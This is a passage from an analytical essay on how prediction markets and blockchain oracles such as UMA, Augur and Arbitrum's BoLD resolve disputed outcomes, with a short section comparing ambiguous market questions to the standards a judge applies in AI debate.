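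Polymarket rebuilt its contracts in November 2026 and kept UMA. Later that month, its documentation still described a $750 bond, a two-hour window and a token vote after a second dispute. It also stated that anyone can propose an answer, which conflicts with the list of approved proposers and may be out of date. Markets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall use a data feed from the oracle company Chainlink instead of UMA. A new aggregator accepts results from any reporting system that Polymarket supports, so the company could presumably add alternatives to UMA later.

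The dispute process was still in use in early December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) describes a market on activity in wallets linked to Bitcoin's anonymous creator. The market went to final review after people challenged two "Yes" proposals. Polymarket's separate US platform does not use UMA. The platform's own staff decide outcomes, according to PolymarketGuide.

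### A proposal for a second tier of review

Liu and colleagues propose keeping the token vote and adding a trusted reviewer above it. When someone disputes an answer, the protocol estimates how much an attacker could gain from a false ruling, and voters must commit enough stake to cover that amount before the vote can start. If an attacker could gain $6.5 million and needs 65% of the votes, voters must commit at least $10 million, so that controlling the vote puts at least $6.5 million of the attacker's stake at risk.

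The market pays out as soon as the vote is decided, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a period such as 48 hours. During that time, anyone who thinks the ruling is wrong can post a bond and send the ruling to the reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that it is wrong, the original payout stands, but the voters who backed the false answer lose their locked stake, which is used to compensate the traders they harmed.

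Voters may commit the same tokens to several markets at once, so the protocol also limits the total amount each voter can cover. A voter with $1 million could cover either of two markets that each need $600,000, but would need other voters to help cover both. Liu and colleagues prove that under these rules no group of voters can profit from a false ruling, even by attacking several markets together.

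Voters also need a reason to study the evidence, so the protocol pays them from a fixed pool for each market, split in proportion to their stakes. In simulations based on past disputes, a pool of about $120 was enough for 99% of the markets the protocol could cover, assuming that checking the evidence costs each voter $1 on average. If it costs $4, the pool needed is about $480, less than one forfeited $750 bond.

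The pools are small partly because the protocol can rely on very few people. A check costs the same whether a voter has staked $1,000 or $1 million, so the cheapest way to reach the required stake is to attract the largest holders. The proposal would therefore do little to spread votes more widely, but it would make large holders risk much more than 0.1% when they vote falsely.

The proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated ruling and that the reviewer always recognises the manipulation. Voters would then try to predict the reviewer instead of each other, as Kleros jurors try to predict the last appeal. That would help in a case like the minerals market, where an honest reviewer could have checked that no agreement existed. Voters who followed the large holder would have risked their whole committed stake.

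The design leaves out markets with no clear right answer, such as the one on whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit, and it would send the 24 markets that were too large for the available stake straight to the reviewer. Liu and colleagues begin their analysis after someone has disputed an answer, so their guarantee does not cover false answers that nobody challenges.

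## Augur: rising bonds and the splitting of the token

A UMA voter who backs a false answer risks 0.1% of their stake. Holders of Augur's token, REP, can lose far more. If a dispute goes far enough, Augur forks, and every holder has to move their REP into a version of the token tied to one answer. Tokens in a false version are supposed to become worthless. Augur went nearly eight years without a fork. The first took place in June 2026, and its organisers started it deliberately as a test.

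### Twelve bonds to a fork

The creator of an Augur market names a designated reporter, who gives the first answer after the event. If that person misses the deadline, anyone else can report. Other holders of REP, Augur's token, can then dispute the answer by staking REP on a different one. They can pool their tokens to fill a large bond, and they get the tokens back if they don't raise enough in time.

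Peterson and colleagues set the size of each bond with a formula. In round n, the bond needed to replace the current answer with another answer, ω, is

B(ω, n) = 2A(n) − 3S(ω, n).

Here, A(n) is the total REP staked on all answers when the round begins, and S(ω, n) is the part already staked on ω.

Suppose the true answer is "Yes", and the designated reporter stakes 100 REP on it. An attacker who wants "No" needs a bond of 2 × 100 − 3 × 0 = 200 REP. That brings the total stake to 300 REP, so restoring "Yes" takes a bond of 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 REP. From then on, each bond is twice the one before.

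| | Answer backed | New bond (REP) | Total on "Yes" | Total on "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Round 1 | No | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Round 2 | Yes | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Round 3 | No | 600 | 400 | 800 |
| Round 4 | Yes | 1,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Round 5 | No | 2,400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Round 11 | No | 153,600 | 102,400 | 204,800 |
| Round 12 | Yes | 307,200 | 409,600 | 204,800 |

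Each time someone fills a bond, the side now ahead has twice as much at stake as the other. If the dispute stops there, taking the losers' stake would earn the winners 50%. Peterson and colleagues lowered this return to 40% in Augur's second version, launched in 2020, by destroying a fifth of the forfeited tokens. For example, if the attacker gave up after round 2, he would lose 200 REP. Augur would destroy 40 and share the other 160 among the winners, who had staked 400 in total.

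With a 40% return, joining a dispute is profitable on average only for someone who is more than 71% sure that their answer will win. Everyone on the winning side earns the same return per token, whether they correct an obvious error in round 1 or join in round 12.

A bond of at least 2.5% of all tokens triggers the fork. With 11 million tokens, the threshold is 275,000, which this dispute crosses in round 12, after about two months. In the second version, the first few rounds can follow each other immediately, but once a bond reaches 0.02% of all tokens, or 2,200 REP, the next round has to wait for a new weekly window. The delay gives honest holders time to raise money for the larger bonds.

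The bonds work badly when the evidence can change between rounds. Peterson and colleagues describe a market creator, Serena, who names her own website as the source that decides the outcome. She reports A, then edits the site to show B. Honest token holders check the site and dispute her report, so she changes the site back to A. Whichever answer wins, some people who reported the evidence accurately lose their stake, and doubling the bonds only increases their losses.

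### Sixty days to choose

A fork over a yes-or-no question creates three versions of the token, one each for "Yes", "No" and "Invalid". Each holder has 60 days to move their tokens into one version and cannot move them again. Tokens staked on an answer during the dispute can go only to that answer's version, so the attacker in the example cannot switch his 204,800 REP to "Yes" when he sees he is losing.

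All other unsettled markets move to the version that receives the most tokens, even if its answer is false. These markets cannot settle during the fork, and *Reporters*, a guide to Augur's first version, says their disputes then have to restart from the first round. Peterson and colleagues call forking "the nuclear option" because of this disruption.

Augur's two versions treat inactive holders differently. In the first, holders could move their tokens whenever they liked, and those who did so within 60 days received 5% extra. In the second, holders who miss the deadline can never move or use their tokens again. This "use it or lose it" rule is meant to bring more honest holders into the fork.

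The deadline also made Augur look much safer in theory, because Peterson and colleagues now assumed that almost all holders would move their tokens and that at least half of all tokens, instead of a fifth, would go to the true version. The total value of REP therefore had to be only 3 times the money in open markets, down from 7.5 times. They aimed for 5 times to leave room for sudden increases in betting, but acknowledged that they could not know in advance how many holders would take part.

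### Why the false version should lose its value

REP holders earn a share of the fees that traders pay. If traders abandon a false version of Augur, as Augur's designers expect, nobody will pay to create markets there, and its tokens will earn no fees. Peterson and colleagues think this is enough to guarantee that holders will dispute every false answer before a fork becomes necessary.

The argument assumes that users will move to the true version and take their fees with them. Traders have to find out which version is true, care enough to switch, and be able to. Exchanges and wallet companies influence this choice by deciding which version to support and which one gets the familiar name. Suppose a false version won the fork and kept most of the software, markets and exchange listings. A trader with no money in the disputed market might stay with the false version for convenience, especially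 if the false answer concerned an obscure event. Its tokens would then keep some value, and the attack would cost less.

The fees also have to be large enough to matter. If Augur has no markets, tokens in the true version earn no more than tokens in the false one. Any difference in price must then come from what people expect Augur to earn later.

Augur tries to keep REP valuable enough by adjusting its fees. Suppose the open markets hold $10 million, which sets the target for REP's total value at $50 million, but the tokens are worth only $25 million. Augur's second version would then double the reporting fee from its starting level of 1% to 2%. Higher fees might make REP more attractive to investors, but they might also drive traders away. Losing traders would reduce the amount an attacker could steal, so Augur could reach its safety target by shrinking the business that gives REP its value.

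A fork is also a poor remedy when honest people disagree. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, argues that forks should help an honest minority escape an attacker who controls most of the tokens, but that when honest holders still disagree after a long series of appeals, it would be better to issue a ruling and keep the community together. Its example is Augur's 2018 market on control of the US House, which might have split the holders if the dispute had gone on long enough.

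### No forks from 2018 to 2025

In 2020, Crowdfund Insider quoted Augur's developers as saying that no market in the first version had come near the fork threshold. No market in the second version forked before 2026. Nobody seems to have published how many markets were disputed in either version, or how many rounds the longest dispute lasted. A researcher could compile both figures, because Augur's bonds are recorded on Ethereum's public ledger.

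The designers can point to the absence of forks as a sign that the threat of one worked. The developers estimated in 2020 that triggering a fork would take about 550,000 REP, then worth $9.1 million. That matches the total both sides would have staked once a bond of 275,000 REP triggered the fork. If the true side posted that last bond, the false side would have staked a third of the total, or about 183,000 REP. An attacker would therefore have risked roughly $3 million to reach a fork he expected to lose.

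But there may also have been little to steal. Omelchenko's *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* describes Augur's history of unreliable software, slow connections to the blockchain and high transaction fees. By October 2025 Augur had no active markets, and its old user interface no longer loaded properly. A thief had no reason to attack it, whether or not the fork would have stopped him. Both explanations predict zero forks, so the absence of forks is almost no help in deciding between them.

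The state of the software is also a reason to doubt that the threat was credible in those later years. Honest holders can defeat a false answer only if they notice the fork and can move their tokens. To keep them attentive, Augur paid a share of each week's fees to holders who checked in, even if they had nothing to report, but with no markets there were no fees to share. If someone had forced a fork in October 2025, most holders would have needed new software within 60 days or had to work with Augur's contracts directly.

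Better evidence would come from periods when the money in open markets was large compared with the value of REP. If nobody attacked then, and an independent check showed that the undisputed answers were right, that would support the deterrence argument. A series of disputes in which false reporters lost their bonds after one or two rounds would also help, since it would show that people were watching.

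### The 2026 fork

Micah Zoltu, a developer who co-wrote the 2018 white paper, proposed in June 2025 to force a fork. He wanted to see the mechanism work, which had never happened because, as he told Omelchenko, forcing a fork is generally unprofitable by design. He also wanted to remove inactive holders, so that REP would again belong to "people who are actually paying attention". With no active markets, a fork would disturb few users.

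By 24 October 2025, Zoltu had collected 200,000 REP from supporters who agreed to lose it in a simulated attack. That is close to the roughly 183,000 REP that the side backing a false answer has staked when its opponents complete the escalation. The price of REP rose more than 50% in a week. Before the test could begin, the team had to build simple tools for reporting answers and moving tokens. The Lituus Foundation, which has overseen Augur's development since 2025, supported the experiment but said it would not take part.

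The disputed market concerned NASA's Artemis II moon mission, so people called the test the Moon Fork. Augur described an eight-week "escalation game" in which REP holders staked against an attacker until one side ran out of money or the fork began. According to Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, the final bond was 275,000 REP and the fork took place on 4 June 2026. Holders then had 60 days to migrate their REP. The migration ended on 3 August, according to CoinGecko's *Convert AUGUR to Norwegian Krone (REPV2_YES_1 to NOK)*.

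Exchanges adopted the "Yes" version of the token. CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price* listed 6.546 million "Yes" tokens in early December 2026, which is 59.5% of the original 11 million. The share of original tokens that moved to "Yes" was probably a little lower, because Augur creates new tokens to reward people who staked on the true answer. If those people had staked about 367,000 REP, a 40% reward would have created about 147,000 tokens, and about 58% of the original tokens would have moved.

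No public tally seems to exist for the other two versions. The attackers' staked tokens could only go to "No", so that version could have received nearly 200,000. If hardly anyone else chose it or "Invalid", then holders did not move about 4.4 million tokens, or 40% of the supply. Some of those holders had probably lost their passwords or forgotten tokens they bought years earlier.

The "Yes" token traded at about 60 cents in early December, down from a high of 99 cents. In January, before the fork, REP cost about 78 cents, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*. If REP's total value had stayed the same while 40% of the tokens dropped out, each remaining token would have risen to about $1.30. Instead, the total fell from about $8.6 million to $3.95 million. Other cryptocurrencies also moved during those months, so this fall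 does not show that the fork reduced REP's value.

These prices come from very little trading. CoinGecko recorded only $812 of trades in the "Yes" token over one day. CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* listed the old token at 59 cents, although holders could no longer use it and nobody had traded it in the previous 24 hours. No price seems to be available for the "No" token. It may well be worthless, as Peterson and colleagues predicted, but no recorded sale confirms this.

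### What a planned fork can show

Augur's supporters describe the fork as a realistic test. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article about the project, contrasts the fork with simulations and audits because participants faced "real incentives". The supporters are partly right. At January's price, holders stood to lose about $8.6 million of tokens by moving to the wrong version or doing nothing. The contracts had never gone through a fork before, and they handled the dispute from the first bonds to the end of the migration.

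The turnout is the most useful result. The safety calculation for Augur's second version required at least half of all tokens to move to the true version, and about 58% did, enough that no false version could have won. Before 2026, the only basis for expecting at least half to move was the assumption that holders would act in their own interest.

A real attack might bring out fewer people. Zoltu announced the test a year in advance, his team built the tools for it, and news sites and price pages told holders to move. If a surprise fork attracted half as many honest tokens, or 29% of the supply, an attacker would need about 3.2 million tokens. These would have been worth $2.5 million at January's price, although buying that many would have pushed the price up. But turnout might be higher if REP were more valuable. Someone with 100 tokens had only $78 to lose in 2026, which may not have been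 worth a transaction fee and an afternoon spent using unfamiliar software.

The bonds were tested under easier conditions than the migration was. Everyone knew that the attackers had raised money in order to lose it, so staking against them offered an almost certain 40% return. If the people staking against the attackers put up 367,000 REP, their stake was worth about $286,000 at January's price. This shows that people will finance a large bond when the answer is clear and the other side has announced that it plans to lose. A holder has much less reason to join against an unknown opponent with more money, on a question that voters might misjudge.

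The fork gives almost no evidence about how holders behave when lying is profitable. Augur had no other active markets for an attacker to steal from, and there are no published reports of anyone offering bribes. The question was also easy because it was about one of the most widely reported spaceflights in decades. Holders had the same reason to choose "Yes" whether they checked the facts or predicted what everyone else would do. The result therefore doesn't distinguish between the designers' view that people follow the truth and the critics' view that they follow the expected majority.

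The fork also provides little support for the claim that fees follow the truth, because neither version had markets that could earn fees afterward. Exchanges listed the "Yes" token, but they were choosing between a version that nearly everyone supported and one that existed only because of the test. A harder case would be a false version with active traders and valuable exchange listings.

Removing inactive holders may still have made Augur safer. Their tokens would not have helped the honest side in a future fork, but an attacker could have bought some of them cheaply. After the migration, nobody can use those tokens to support a false answer. The remaining holders have also shown, by migrating, that they will act at least once.

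On the other hand, the smaller supply and lower price make it cheap to cause another fork. The threshold is still 2.5% of the supply, which is now 6.546 million tokens, so it takes about 164,000 tokens to reach it. The false side would lose about 109,000 tokens by the time the fork began, worth around $65,000. An attacker who also filled every bond on the true side would recover most of that through the 40% reward, leaving a net loss of about $13,000. He would need nearly $200,000 of tokens to do this, and other holders would probably compete for the profitable bonds. Still, causing a fork just to freeze Augur's markets for two months would cost much less than winning one.

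### The Lituus redesign

The Lituus Foundation published a plan in January 2026 for Augur Lituus, a new system that would settle questions for other companies' prediction markets and financial programs and keep the fork as the last resort. The Defiant reports that attacking it would cost about 134% of the combined value of all the tokens, compared with about 92% under the previous design.

The increase comes from a second purchase the attacker would have to make. After a fork, the new system would create replacement tokens and auction them. Suppose an attacker moved six million of the original 11 million tokens into a false version. To restore the supply, the system would auction about five million more, and he would have to buy many of them to keep control. In the old design, the first purchase would be enough for control.

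The white paper calls truth-telling under this design a "strictly dominant strategy", meaning that it pays best whatever other holders do. The percentages support only a much weaker claim. Even with the auction, a holder who moves to the true version profits only if other people later use that version. If most traders, exchanges and buyers adopted a false version by mistake, an honest holder could lose money.

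The Moon Fork tested the existing rules, so it provides no evidence about the auction. The auction would also need honest bidders with enough money to make the attacker pay a high price. On some days only a few hundred dollars of REP is traded, so there might be very few such bidders.

According to *Our Work On Augur*, the Lituus Foundation stopped building a prototype of a new design in 2025, at least for a time, after finding a critical flaw in the incentives. The foundation caught the flaw in its own review before launch, but the episode also shows that designers can at first miss a serious mistake in a plausible set of incentives.

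The protection from a higher percentage also depends on the token's total value. At the early December value of $3.95 million, an attack costing 134% of that value would take about $5.3 million, so a false ruling worth $6 million would still be profitable. Under the existing rules, which aim for a token value of five times the money in open markets, the same tokens could safely support only about $790,000 of bets. Augur would need a much more valuable token to settle markets as large as UMA's, but the token is unlikely to become that valuable until people trust Augur with larger markets.

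## Disputes over what the question means

The Moon Fork used a question that nobody was likely to misread. In many of the best-known disputes, though, both sides largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about whether it satisfied the wording of the question. Defenders of bonded games can argue that these questions were too badly written for any tribunal to resolve well, while critics can argue that token holders were free to choose the answer. The ruling in the minerals market was plainly false, because voters affirmed an agreement that did not exist. Other cases are harder to classify because the literal wording of the rules conflicted with their purpose, an everyday word was left undefined, or the rules did not fully specify timing or sources.

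### The letter of the rules against their purpose

In 2018 an Augur market asked which party would control the US House of Representatives after the November midterm elections. The Democrats won, but the market closed before the new House met in January. Its creator reported "Republicans" because they still held the majority on the closing date. Tony Sheng, who wrote a newsletter about cryptocurrency, described four successful disputes that moved the answer to "Democrats" and back to "Republicans" twice. A month after the first report, the market was still unsettled.

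*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* describes this as a split between literalists and people who follow the spirit of the rules. "Democrats" seems the better answer, because the Republicans would keep their majority until January however people voted, and few traders would bet on a certainty. But a tribunal could reach that answer with confidence only if Augur had told reporters to put a question's evident purpose above its closing date, and the bonds could not supply that instruction. If the first report had carried 100 REP, four disputes would have left 1,600 REP behind "Republicans" and 800 behind "Democrats". Whichever reading won, people who had read the question in good faith would have lost money.

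A similar problem arose in Polymarket's market on whether Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, would reach a cease-fire. Osipovich and Kessler report that Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian trader, bet $567 on "No" because he thought Hezbollah would never agree. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. According to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*, 87% of the UMA vote was in favor of counting this truce.

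Wilhelm's case relies on the market's wording, since Hezbollah and the Lebanese government are different parties. The best argument for "Yes" is that the market was about whether the fighting would stop, and a truce covering Lebanon was meant to stop it. If the rules had required Hezbollah's own consent, a tribunal could have ruled truthfully by checking whether Hezbollah gave it. The vote shows which reading most voters backed or expected to win, but ballots don't record reasons, so future traders still have to guess what "reach a cease-fire" requires.

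Unclear questions also cause trouble where no token holders are involved. Kalshi, whose own staff settle its markets, ran a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in Iran on 28 February 2026. Under the rules, quoted in Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, the market would pay out at the last price before his death if he left office solely because he died. That price was about two cents, so people who had bet on his removal got almost nothing.

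Next Event Horizon reproduces a statement in which Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, defended the clause as a way to stop people profiting from a death. He added, as DL News' *Kalshi points to ‘death carveout’ in Khamenei market as punters revolt* also reports, that US-regulated companies may not run a market that settles directly on someone's death. The losing traders could point to the title, which any ordinary reader would take to include being killed, and to Kalshi's promotion of the market while reports of the death were spreading. A truthful ruling was available because the written rules covered the event. The moment of death remained open, and Kalshi chose the time of the first strike, 1:14 a.m. Eastern. It also refunded fees and reimbursed people who had bought at higher prices later that day. The refunds addressed the misleading title, which no ruling on the rules could have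 fixed.

### An everyday word without a definition

Another Polymarket market asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July 2025. As Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025) explains, "Yes" required a photograph or video of him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he attended a NATO event in a matching jacket and trousers with a less traditional cut than a classic Western suit. The BBC and one of Polymarket's official accounts called the outfit a suit.

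UMA's final ruling was "No". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. It also quotes a menswear expert who thought the June outfit met the technical definition but said "most people would not think of that as a suit".

More evidence about the clothes could not have settled the dispute, because everyone had seen the pictures. A tribunal would have needed a rule on whether to follow tailors, the general public or the press. One losing trader argued that articles in reputable outlets already amounted to a "credible reporting consensus". If the rules made such a consensus decisive, voters had a standard to apply and "No" is hard to defend; otherwise, both answers were reasonable.

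The dispute took nine days. Traders exchanged $242 million in total, more than 57% of it (about $138 million) in the last six days, after the pictures were public. By then they could learn little more about what Zelensky had worn, so they were mostly betting on how UMA would rule. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* makes the same point about a later market, on whether the United States and Iran would agree to a permanent peace deal by 15 June 2026.

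The later market, on a permanent Iran peace deal, did define its key word. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a deal had to indicate explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. The two countries' memorandum announced a permanent end to military operations but also gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. During the vote, more than 99% of the voting power backed "Yes", which became the ruling.

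Losing traders also objected to the date. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that the official signing took place on 17 June, although public confirmation by both governments before the deadline would have been enough. A tribunal could have determined from the governments' statements whether both had confirmed the deal in time, but whether a deal with a 60-day negotiating period was permanent was a matter of interpretation. Voters settled both issues with a single "Yes", so the near-unanimous vote does not show how carefully anyone checked the dates.

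### Gaps about timing and sources

A Polymarket market asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until it filed a report on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that Polymarket then added a note to the market saying, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." UMA voters ruled "No" on 3 June.

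The case for "No" is that a market needs a cut-off for evidence, because otherwise it might have to stay open indefinitely in case an undisclosed sale came to light. This is a good reason to write a cut-off into the rules before people trade, but a weak one for ignoring the company's own report when it arrives one day later. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that the versions of the market ending on 30 June and 31 December settled as "Yes" without dispute, so the sale itself was not in doubt.

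One trader, who reported losing $500,000, argued that Polymarket would have closed the market on 31 May if confirmation had to come by then. This argument is weak because Polymarket routinely leaves markets open for trading until they settle. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that William Wood and Thomas Bush sued in New York on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices. They make a stronger argument, that the rules made information from Strategy the primary source and that Polymarket added the confirmation requirement afterwards.

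If their account of the rules is right, the truthful answer was "Yes", and a tribunal could have reached it. In that case, the vote not only added delay but also enforced a condition that traders had not seen when they bet. Among these unclear cases, the Strategy market is therefore the strongest candidate for a ruling that was simply wrong.

Polymarket's own Khamenei market also depended on timing. It asked whether he would be out as supreme leader by 28 February. Next Event Horizon and DL News both describe it as settling with little controversy, but Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that it had still not paid out on 3 March. Traders had bet more than $115 million and were arguing over the timeline of the attack. The argument for "Yes" was that he died in strikes on the last qualifying day. People holding "No" could still win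 if the death, or whatever confirmation the rules required, came after the deadline. A tribunal could have ruled truthfully once it had a reliable time of death and knew which time zone and which confirmation counted. Delay could be useful here because, unlike in the suit market, the relevant fact was still coming to light and better evidence might arrive.

Disputes can also tie up more money than the markets are worth. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* describes 40 proposed answers about a motor race, all disputed because the proposer had not waited for the cars to be inspected. Each side posted a $750 bond per dispute, which tied up $60,000 over markets worth about $10,000. Voters unanimously ruled "too early", although UMA's published instructions did not mention inspections. A sentence specifying which result counted would have prevented all 40 disputes.

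### Why unclear questions reach the final vote

Bonds do little to keep such questions from reaching the tribunal. Someone with no other stake would lose money on average by disputing an answer to a question that could go either way. But one trader in the Strategy market held about 49,700 "Yes" shares, which would have paid $49,700. For that trader, a $750 bond is worth posting if it adds about a 1.5% chance of changing the result. Traders who are about to lose a large position therefore have a strong incentive to look for a doubtful reading and push it to a vote.

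Unclear wording also weakens the defence against corruption. UMA and Augur rely on a false ruling making their tokens less valuable. If a large holder backs a plausible reading that suits it, nobody can prove that the ruling was false, and the price may not fall. The critics are right to worry about these markets even when neither answer is clearly untrue, because voters can favour their own bets while their tokens lose little value. The Defiant noted that there was no proof of such manipulation in the suit market.

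These cases do not show that escalation usually gets plain facts wrong, because the parties accepted the main events, apart from the timing questions in the two Iran markets. The optimists can fairly leave the suit market out of a count of factual errors, but that reasoning does not extend to every controversial market, since the Strategy market's rules may have supported only one answer.

### The case for ruling anyway

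Somebody has to decide where the money goes, because leaving it locked up harms both sides and even a refund takes winnings from people who may have been right. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* argues for a ruling even when honest people still disagree, since token holders who dislike the result can tolerate it if they think the case is not worth splitting the community over.

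Consistent rulings are useful even when another answer would have been equally reasonable. After UMA voters ruled in May that Zelensky's outfit was not a suit, traders could use that decision to predict the next one. By following it in June, voters made the meaning of "suit" more predictable, much as courts do when they follow precedent. But this works only if traders can find the earlier ruling and the two cases are alike. Someone who relied on the BBC's description would not have known that UMA voters had their own idea of what counts as a suit. Precedent can also preserve a bad first decision, because voters are safer following it if they expect others to.

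### What a debate judge has to interpret

None of these sources discusses AI debate, but the same problem arises when a judge must decide whether an answer is good, safe or helpful. Suppose a user asks an AI system whether she can take two common medicines together, and it replies that she can, at the usual doses. If it has the dose wrong, an opponent can point out the error, and the judge can check one line in a reference book.

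Now suppose the doses are right and both debaters agree that one patient in 50,000 has a serious reaction. One argues that a safe answer must mention this, and the other argues that listing every rare reaction would bury the warnings that matter. More facts about the drug won't narrow this dispute. Further rounds of debate may give the judge better reasons for deciding how rare a reaction must be before a safe answer can omit it, but they cannot reveal which threshold the developer meant by "safe".

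If the judge chooses one anyway, training will reward it. If 60% of judges want the warning, a debater who always argues for it will win about 60% of such debates, whatever the developer intended. Debaters gain by learning the judges' preferences, as traders gained by predicting UMA's voters. This may be acceptable if the developer wants the system to reflect those preferences, but it is a problem if the developer had a different standard in mind and treats the verdicts as findings about safety.

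Recursive oversight doesn't remove the difficulty, because a claim such as "this plan is safe" can break down into many factual claims and one judgment about acceptable risk. If the judge interprets "acceptable risk" differently in different branches, the results may not combine into a coherent answer. Debate has an advantage over a token vote here because its transcript can show that the debaters agree on the facts and which two readings divide them, so the developer knows what to clarify.

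### Clearer rules, "unresolvable" verdicts and clarification

Clearer wording would have prevented some of these disputes. Metaculus' *Will Democrats win control of the US House of Representatives in 2018* depended on whether the Democrats won at least 218 seats, with the January election of the Speaker as a fallback. Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus* also based the result on seats won, and named *The New York Times* as the source. Either rule would have settled Augur's House market without a dispute over its closing date. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit sources, cut-off times and rules for unusual cases.

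Question writers cannot foresee every ambiguity, however. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's US platform would go "live" that year. Traders disagreed over whether opening it to a few testers counted.

Naming one source can create a different weakness, because that source can be pressured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Israeli journalist named Fabian received threats over a short post about an Iranian missile, because a Polymarket dispute depended on the post. At least one bettor offered him a share of the profits to change it. Several independent sources would be harder to pressure, but the rules would then have to cover cases where the sources disagree.

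An "unresolvable" verdict is for questions that the rules don't answer. Augur's version is "Invalid", which covers ambiguous or subjective wording and questions where none of the listed answers is correct. In Peterson and colleagues' design, the market's creator, who is best placed to write a clear question, must post a validity bond and loses it if the market is ruled Invalid. The required bond grows when many recent markets have been invalid.

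But somebody still has to decide whether a question is unclear, and traders can make or lose money on that decision too. UMA's "unknown" ruling pays 50 cents a share. At one point in the Strategy dispute, "Yes" shares cost 12 cents and "No" shares 89 cents, so an "unknown" ruling would have earned a "Yes" buyer 38 cents a share and cost a "No" buyer 39 cents. People on the losing side of a clear question can therefore gain by making it look unclear.

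The "Invalid" option can also split honest voters in an Augur fork, where the version with the most tokens wins. If 28% of tokens move to "Yes" and 27% to "Invalid", an attacker who moves 30% to "No" will win, but would lose if the other 55% had all moved to the same version.

A debate judge could return "unresolvable" when the standard does not decide the case. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and "unresolvable" 0, a debater with a 20% chance of winning expects −0.6, so it would do better by confusing the judge into returning "unresolvable". To discourage this, the judge could require anyone who claims that the standard is unclear to state two reasonable readings and show that the agreed facts lead to different verdicts under each. The opponent could then challenge either reading.

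It works best for a question's author to clarify it before anyone has a stake in the answer. Polymarket issued its note in the Strategy market after the event and while people were trading, so it effectively ruled in favour of one side. AI developers have more freedom, because no outside bettor loses money when they explain what they meant by "safe". They can withhold the reward from the unclear debate, revise the instructions and have the judge hear the debate again. They would also need to recheck earlier verdicts that relied on the old wording, since the system may already have learned from them.

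## Whether the honest side can afford to win

Clear wording and a truthful tribunal don't help the honest side if it runs out of money or time first. In the earlier Reality.eth example, Ana and Carla knew the right answer but lost because they couldn't match Ben's next bond. Disputes about computations are the most favourable to the honest side, since the parties can narrow the question until a machine can settle it. People can also break an ordinary-language argument into pieces, but the honest side may not know which piece is wrong.

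### Halving a computation

Some blockchain networks process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and report the results to it. In a common design called the optimistic rollup, a result posted with a bond stands unless somebody objects in time, as with an optimistic oracle. Re-running the whole computation on Ethereum would cost too much, so an objection starts a bisection game instead.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between Daria, who posted a result, and Charlie, who disputes it. They agree on the computation's starting state but not on its state after N steps. Daria posts a short fingerprint of the state she claims for the halfway point. Charlie has run the computation himself, so he compares her fingerprint with his own. If the two match, her error is in the second half, and if they differ, it is in the first. He picks the half with the error, and they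 repeat the process on it.

Suppose N is 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion steps. Ten rounds leave about a billion steps in dispute, 20 leave about a million, 30 leave 1,024, and 40 leave one. Daria must then prove that single step, and Ethereum checks her proof. If the parties post 15 evenly spaced fingerprints per round instead of one, each round divides the number of disputed steps by 16, so ten rounds are enough.

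An honest player who replies in time always wins this game, because they can check every fingerprint against their own run. Each player has a clock, as in chess. Alvarez and colleagues allow about a week in case an attacker blocks the honest player's messages, plus several hours for the moves themselves.

### Many opponents at once

A defender who is certain to beat one opponent may still be unable to afford to fight a hundred. Donno (2024), in *Fraud proofs war*, describes exhaustion attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants and tries to make the defenders run out of money first.

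Arbitrum, which runs one of these cheaper networks, had no good defence in its original protocol. If everyone could play all their opponents at once, five honest parties facing 100 attackers would play 500 games, and each honest party would need its own bond. If everyone played one game at a time, an attacker could have its own accounts play each other and lose as slowly as possible, and ten accounts could delay the result by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore let only a small group of approved parties take part.

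BoLD, the replacement, requires each party to commit at the start to the computation's whole history, not just its final state. A correct history then allows only one valid move at each stage, and anyone who has run the computation can make it. If Alice posts the correct history and goes offline, Charlie can continue from her last move, even if they have never communicated. The correct result needs only one opening bond, however many people defend it.

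BoLD also limits the delay. A claim wins once it has gone unopposed for about a week in total. Arbitrum puts the longest total delay at 14 days, with seven for objections and seven more to settle the dispute. During that time everyone withdrawing money to Ethereum has to wait, including people not involved in the dispute.

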